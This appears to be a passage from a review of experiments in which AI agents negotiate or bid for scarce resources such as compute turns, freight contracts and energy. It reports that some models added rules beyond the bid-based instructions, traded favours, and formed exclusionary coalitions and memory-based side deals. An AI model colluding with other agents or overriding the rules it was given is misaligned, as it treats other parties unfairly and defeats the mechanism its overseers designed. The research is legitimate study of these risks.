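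Programs that bid for computing time are an old idea, but these agents would represent people with conflicting wishes, so the market would have to settle disagreements. The case for such a market rests on economic theory, comparisons with existing markets and other researchers' experiments. Some of that evidence points to problems. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and they accept that equal budgets might therefore not make the bidding fair.

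*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a trial of such a market. Five coding agents, each with its own task and deadline, bid credits for turns on the one machine where they can run programs. The researchers tested eight models and analysed more than 1,500 records of their behaviour. The instructions made bids the main basis for deciding who went first, but newer models added other rules. Claude Opus 5 appealed to its reputation in 30 per cent of negotiating rounds and traded favours in 19 per cent. Several models also formed coalitions that excluded others, in up to 6 per cent of rounds.

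Copies of the model GLM-5.3 formed coalitions only when they could remember earlier rounds, and then did so in 27 per cent of rounds. In another test, one agent started with 1,500 credits and the others with 1,000. It won first place in 45 per cent of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its credits left, but in only 11 per cent once it had less than a third. Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether the side deals made the group's results better or worse. Either way, an auction that would be fair among strangers may become unfair when agents can talk privately and remember favours.

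Bargaining power also depends on which side of a market is scarcer. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which programs negotiated for carriers and their customers. One trained program acting for a carrier beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When customers were scarce, it won business in 16 per cent of negotiations, compared with 62 per cent in a balanced market.

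### Prompted goals and assigned scarcity

In most of these experiments, the agents' goals come from a few sentences in a prompt, and small changes to those sentences can greatly affect the results. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a version of the hidden-capacity game with larger commercial models and told them the capacity. With three agents and room for one, groups told to be cautious overloaded the resource in 25 per cent of rounds, and groups told to be optimistic did so in 89 per cent. Agents choosing by coin flip would have overloaded it in 26 per cent.

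Mori and Johnson also report that larger models did worse than smaller ones, with overloads in 72.5 per cent of rounds compared with 53.8 per cent. But the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities in the prompts, so model size may not be the cause. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups prompted to be altruistic did better when a resource grew back slowly, and selfish groups did better when it was plentiful. A superintelligent system's goals might come from its training and be much harder to change than a prompt.

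Agents may also ignore the stakes that an experiment gives them. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports that none of 540 agents drawing on a resource chose to take as much as possible. For 141 of them, taking a lot was the only way to stay solvent and would have harmed nobody, yet 22 to 32 per cent of these became insolvent. They may have been following a cooperative habit from training. Such restraint is weak evidence about how a system would behave if it really needed the resource and understood its situation.

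None of the agents was superintelligent. A superintelligent system would probably find the plan that kept the energy store half full, and it could give its parts better ways to avoid choosing the same job. But greater ability would not by itself remove a conflict between parts that each wanted the apples for itself, and it might make the parts better at fighting over them.

The experimenters also decided what was scarce. Johnson's agents couldn't build another charging point, and the agents with the energy store couldn't add a second one or invent a new use for electricity. Even in the plentiful conditions, Johnson's capacity never reached seven, so there was never room for every agent at once. The energy store met every agent's needs only because the researchers had fixed those needs in advance. Experiments with a fixed supply and fixed needs can't show whether a system that could expand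 its own supply and choose its own projects would escape these shortages or create new ones.
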